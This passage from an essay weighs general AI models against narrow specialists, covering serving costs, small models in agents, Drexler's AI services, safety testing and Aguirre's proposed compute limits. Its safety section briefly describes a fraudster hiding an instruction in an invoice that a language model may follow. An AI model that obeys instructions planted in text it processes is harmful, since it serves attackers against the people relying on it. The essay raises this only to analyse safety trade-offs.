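High accuracy is still costly, though. A factory that needs an exact count can't use a model with the counting problems that Bengio and colleagues noted. Someone should repeat the calculation for general models that work from a prompt, because the 2026 follow-up still relies on fine-tuning and on a survey from late 2023.

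A general model also has more kinds of customers to share its costs than a shared specialist does. Only bakeries pay for an ingredient checker, but law firms and laboratories also help pay for a general model. A baker who already uses the general model to write letters can try it for checking flour without the developer having to sell them another product.

### Small language models inside agents

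The strongest recent case for specialists in language work concerns AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out a job. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that most of a typical agent's calls to its model are short, repetitive and narrow. For example, an agent may use a huge general model thousands of times a day to turn a customer's message into a form with the same six fields. They propose using small models by default and large ones only where a job needs broad reasoning or open conversation. They define a small model as one that runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant roughly under 10 billion weights.

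By one estimate, serving a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning the smaller model takes a few hours on graphics chips, so a developer can correct a fault overnight. A small model trained on a single output format is also less likely to reply in a different one and crash the software that reads its answer.

They describe how to convert an existing agent:

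1. Record the agent's calls to the large model, with the answers, and remove private data.
2. Use software to group similar calls, which reveals the recurring tasks.
3. Choose a small model for each task and fine-tune it on 10,000 to 100,000 recorded examples, possibly by training it to imitate the large model.
4. Send those calls to the small model from then on, and retrain it as the work changes.

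Nobody has to list the tasks in advance, because the records show which ones come up. But the method only works for common tasks. A task that comes up ten times a day takes almost three years to produce 10,000 examples. The large general model also has to do every task first, so the specialists depend on it for their training data and for any tasks they can't handle.

Belcak and colleagues examined three open-source agents and estimated that small models could handle 40%, 60% and 70% of the agents' model calls. They judged this from what the calls involve and didn't replace the models and measure the results. The researchers work at NVIDIA, and their examples of small models include NVIDIA's own.

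Belcak and colleagues answer two main objections. The first is that larger models of the same generation usually understand language better. They reply that fine-tuning can make up the difference on one task, and that agents already break hard problems into easy steps. The second is that large shared services keep their machines busy, and they admit that the outcome here is uncertain. Suppose a small model costs one-twentieth as much per call as a large one when both run at full load. If a company rents a server for the small model and uses it only 2% of the time, each call costs 50 times the full-load price, which makes the large model cheaper. The small model is cheaper only if its server is busy more than 5% of the time.

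Running the model on a machine the company already owns avoids much of this problem. In a letter published by NVIDIA, a reader added that many banks and other companies can't send personal data to an outside model. For them, a local model may be the only option, whatever the price per call.

### Replies to the case for small models

*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) tested the claim on search and programming tasks of different lengths. Small agents came close to large ones on simple tasks but fell further behind as tasks became more complex. The paper concludes that developers should choose model size task by task. These findings are compatible with using small models for many of an agent's calls, but they count against building whole agents from them.

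The gap is very wide on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test in which agents configure systems, repair code and process data by typing commands. According to *Blind Spots* (2026), the best systems complete 87.4% of the tasks and the strongest small model 28.8%. Small models find correct solutions more often when given more attempts, but they remain poor at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. A company therefore can't easily solve the problem by paying for cheap extra attempts, because someone still has to pick the right answer. However, the tasks are long and varied, and Belcak and colleagues never proposed small models for the hardest of them.

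Some of the difficulty comes from the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) found that small models often do badly in a harness designed for a large one. If a small model makes mistakes when given a long list of tools, for example, the developer can hide the unused ones and combine several steps into a single tool. The paper studies how to automate such changes, using three small models and seven business tasks, and aims for agents that cost 90% less to run. The changes move some of the skill from the model into the software, much as OpenAI's engineers did with the strategy for o1-ioi. Developers have to make them again for each new task unless the automation is very good.

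*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends using small models by default and a large one for difficult reasoning, long documents and decisions that affect safety. This saves money only if the agent identifies the difficult cases. Suppose a call costs one cent with a small model and 20 cents with a large one, and every call goes to the small model first. If 10% of calls then go to the large model, the average cost is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 cents. If 95% do, it is 20 cents, the same as using the large model for everything. And when the small model is wrong but confident, the agent doesn't call the large one. Partly for this reason, *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) emphasises checking, and says that a company that tests its system thoroughly against its real needs may find that a smaller, dedicated model is good enough.

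### Drexler's services

Engineers still have to build these narrow systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler considered what happens if AI systems do that work too.

Drexler argued that very advanced AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. Developing an AI system is itself a set of tasks, which include describing the need, gathering data, choosing a design, and training, testing and deploying the system. If AI systems can do each of these tasks, together they can provide the service of developing new services, producing a new narrow system whenever a new need appears. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services. The development services can also improve one another, so progress may be very fast without any one system rewriting itself.

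Drexler pointed out that engineers can separate learning a job from doing it, although a person does both with the same brain. A capable machine therefore need not be a broad learner. The learning can take place in a development process that people supervise, while the finished product just does its job. In the biologist's case, the development services would request sample slides, fine-tune a vision model, test it on slides they had held back, and deliver a classifier that can only label dots. This meets the laboratory's needs, and the classifier can do it without knowledge of law or programming.

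This directly answers the cost premise, even granting that useful tasks are endless and that people can't specify them one by one. In the cost model, *b* falls towards *a*, so a general system loses its advantage however many tasks there are. Drexler also allowed for services with broad knowledge, such as a good understanding of language, so pointing out that a translator must know a lot about the world doesn't refute him.

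Ngo's doubt about broad roles with little data, such as the chief executive's, is harder to answer. A development service needs examples or a reliable test before it can train a specialist, and nobody has either for running a company. Dividing the job into forecasting, budgeting and hiring makes each part easier, but someone must still notice when a new hire has made the forecast behind the budget obsolete. Drexler would leave such decisions to people, who would get plans and criticism from several competing services. That arrangement is attractive when people have time to compare plans, but when they don't, a company will be tempted to let one system see everything and decide.

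### Judging a system by how fast it specialises

Goldfeder and colleagues start from the limits of generality but reach a position fairly close to Drexler's. They want engineers to pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, their alternative to AGI, by building the strongest specialist systems for high-stakes fields such as medicine, combining them where necessary, and deliberately designing how they coordinate.

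They also use the number of tasks to support their side. The range of possible skills has no limit, so testing a system on one skill after another would never end. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, partly because the tests would have to keep growing. Their own measure is speed of learning, which a tester can check on a sample of new tasks.

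How much of the long tail of small tasks narrow systems can cover also depends on how quickly they learn each one. If a laboratory has a hundred small tasks a day, as Patel thinks, a system that needs an hour to learn each one takes 100 hours to learn a single day's tasks and never catches up. At five minutes each, it needs a little over eight hours. That leaves no time to record 10,000 examples of each task, so the system would have to learn from a few examples and an explanation. Prompting a general model is already an attempt to do this.

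The remaining difference from general AI is mostly in what happens after a system has learned a task. Drexler's product stays fixed until the development services replace it. Goldfeder and colleagues leave the design open, though they favour systems with several kinds of model and an internal simulation of the world for planning. A general model keeps its other abilities while it does the new task, whether or not the task needs them. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave others to define which tasks are useful. Slow and expensive specialising is good enough if the useful tasks are a few hundred very valuable problems such as protein folding, but only very fast learners qualify if they include the laboratory task with the dots.

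### Is a system that builds specialists itself general?

A compiler can turn a programmer's instructions into a working program for any purpose, from games to payrolls. Nobody calls it a general intelligence, because the programmer has supplied every step. Suppose instead that the biologist says only "help me get through these slides". To build the right classifier, a system has to work out that the job is to find macrophages, then find out what else looks like one and which mistakes would spoil the experiment. This takes broad understanding, even though the classifier itself can be narrow. A system that builds specialists is therefore general to the extent that it can turn a vague request into a precise specification on its own.

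Current models are very good at the later stages, with an 87.4% success rate on Terminal-Bench. That benchmark covers much of the practical work of building software, but its tasks come with a stated goal and an automatic check. The invoice task in *AppSci-Bench* is closer to the biologist's request because the model has to ask for the rule.

Agents can also train other models. In 2024 OpenAI published MLE-bench, a test based on 75 past Kaggle competitions in which the agent has to train a model that makes good predictions. The best agent at the time reached at least bronze-medal level in about 17% of them, and later agents have done much better. Until recently, small models seemed unsuited to this work, partly because they lose track of information in long inputs. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) describes an attempt to run such an agent on a small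 local model by giving it a memory of earlier cases. But a Kaggle competition comes with labelled data and a scoring rule, which a small laboratory lacks. Success at MLE-bench shows that a builder can automate much of the engineering that cost $1,765,000 in the computer vision study, but it doesn't show that the builder can decide what to build.

A general model can also write a program that passes some of the work to a smaller model. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) tested this on AppWorld, a set of jobs in simulated everyday apps. A larger model wrote programs that could call a small model on the user's own machine whenever a step required understanding text. The paper compared these with programs that contained no language model. On the jobs where the larger model chose to use the small one, success rose from 0% to 28.6% with one program-writing model, from 2.4% to 38.1% with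 another and from 13.8% to 48.3% with a third. More than half of those jobs still failed. The small model wasn't specialized, so the result supports dividing work by difficulty more than by subject.

In all of these cases, a broadly trained model decides what needs doing, and something narrower or smaller does part of it. Drexler's argument therefore supports narrow products, but making them probably takes a fairly general system. Drexler could answer that the builder is itself a collection of services, with separate ones for interviewing users, finding data and testing. The whole collection would still handle unfamiliar requests, which is what Ngo meant by generalising, so splitting it up doesn't make it less general. The split does let people inspect what passes between services.

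### The safety case for staying narrow

Wang and colleagues give three reasons why a narrow system is easier to test than a general one. Evaluators know what to measure because the system has a stated purpose, they can cover the situations it will meet because its range of inputs is limited, and different evaluators can repeat the same test and get the same result. A general model has no single purpose, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, and scores on those tests are often poor predictors of how well the model will do a particular job.

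Test results can be stronger evidence for a narrow system than for a general one. Suppose a company picks 300 invoices at random and its invoice checker gets all of them right. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. This holds only while new invoices come from the same mix as the 300. A general model that strangers use for anything they like has no fixed mix of tasks to sample from.

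A company can run the same test on a general model if it uses the model only for invoices, so much of the advantage comes from limiting what the system is used for. But a general model keeps abilities that the job doesn't need. If a fraudster hides an instruction to approve an invoice in its text, a language model may follow it, while a classifier trained only to sort invoices doesn't follow written instructions. Someone who steals the classifier also can't use it to write malicious software.

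A narrow system can still do harm. A program that only screens job applicants can discriminate against thousands of people, and one that only finds flaws in software can help a thief. Connected services can also fail together, as XCON's rules did, in ways that testing each one separately misses.

Wang and colleagues conclude that laws should mostly target uses and their effects. A hiring law can then cover both a purpose-built screening program and a chatbot that a manager asks to rank applicants. Laws aimed at the models themselves often fit only narrow models or only general ones. A bill in New Mexico would have required developers to disclose which factors in the data produce a system's outputs. That makes sense for a credit score but hardly for a model trained on much of the web. The European Union's AI Act instead has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. Lawmakers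 who regulate general models as such tend to rely on measurable properties like computing power, which Wang and colleagues consider poor indicators of most kinds of harm.

### A proposal to keep AI limited

Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* is one of the most detailed proposals for restraint in AI development. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. He thinks the danger lies in systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. He would stop developers from building these and encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties. AlphaFold, for example, is extremely good at its task but neither general nor autonomous.

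Aguirre proposes legal limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. Developers of systems that combine breadth, power and independence would also be strictly liable for harm, while makers of clearly limited tools would face lighter rules. The training limit is about 50 times outside estimates for GPT-4, so the proposal leaves room for broad models. It restricts how far developers can combine the three properties, but is less strict than a rule that allowed only single-task systems.

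Wang and colleagues' objection to computing limits applies here, since a better training method could produce a dangerous system with fewer operations. Aguirre's defenders can reply that a regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge intelligence, and that liability covers some of what the limit misses. Drexler's services raise a harder problem, because a company could connect a planner, a development service and thousands of permitted specialists into a system with all three properties, even if no single part has all three. A regulator would have to assess the connected system, whose boundaries are at least as hard to define as those of a task.

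### What restraint would cost

The value lost by allowing only narrow systems depends on how much value lies in the long tail of tasks. Take a million possible tasks again, with the most valuable worth $1 billion over the life of a system. Suppose developers build a specialist only for a task worth at least what the specialist costs, and adapt a general system only to tasks worth at least the $1,000 that each adaptation costs. The general system still costs $1 billion to develop. The table shows the value left after these costs if value falls as 1/rank and if it falls as 1/rank².

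| What developers may use | Value falls as 1/rank | Value falls as 1/rank squared |
|---|---|---|
| One general system | $12.4 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Specialists at $100,000 each | $8.8 billion | $1.62 billion |
| Specialists at $5,000 each | $11.8 billion | $1.64 billion |

If value falls steeply from one task to the next, a ban on general systems costs nothing, because a hundred specialists at $100,000 each capture almost all the value and a general system isn't worth its development cost. If value falls gently, the ban costs $3.6 billion, or 29% of what the general system would have produced. Most of that loss comes from tasks worth less than $100,000 each, which is too little to justify building a specialist. If specialists cost $5,000 each, the loss shrinks to $0.6 billion, or 5%.

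Whether $3.6 billion is too much depends on how much harm a ban would prevent. If a general system could cause a $1 trillion disaster, a ban would be worth $3.6 billion as long as it lowered the probability of that disaster by more than 0.36 percentage points. People disagree far more about that probability than about the price of a specialist.

The price of a specialist may also depend on the policy. Building one for $5,000 probably requires a general model to interpret the request, write the software and label the examples. A law that banned all general systems, including those used to build specialists, could push the price back towards $100,000 and raise the cost of restraint from $0.6 billion to $3.6 billion. Aguirre's proposal would avoid some of that increase because it would let people keep using broad models to build narrow ones.
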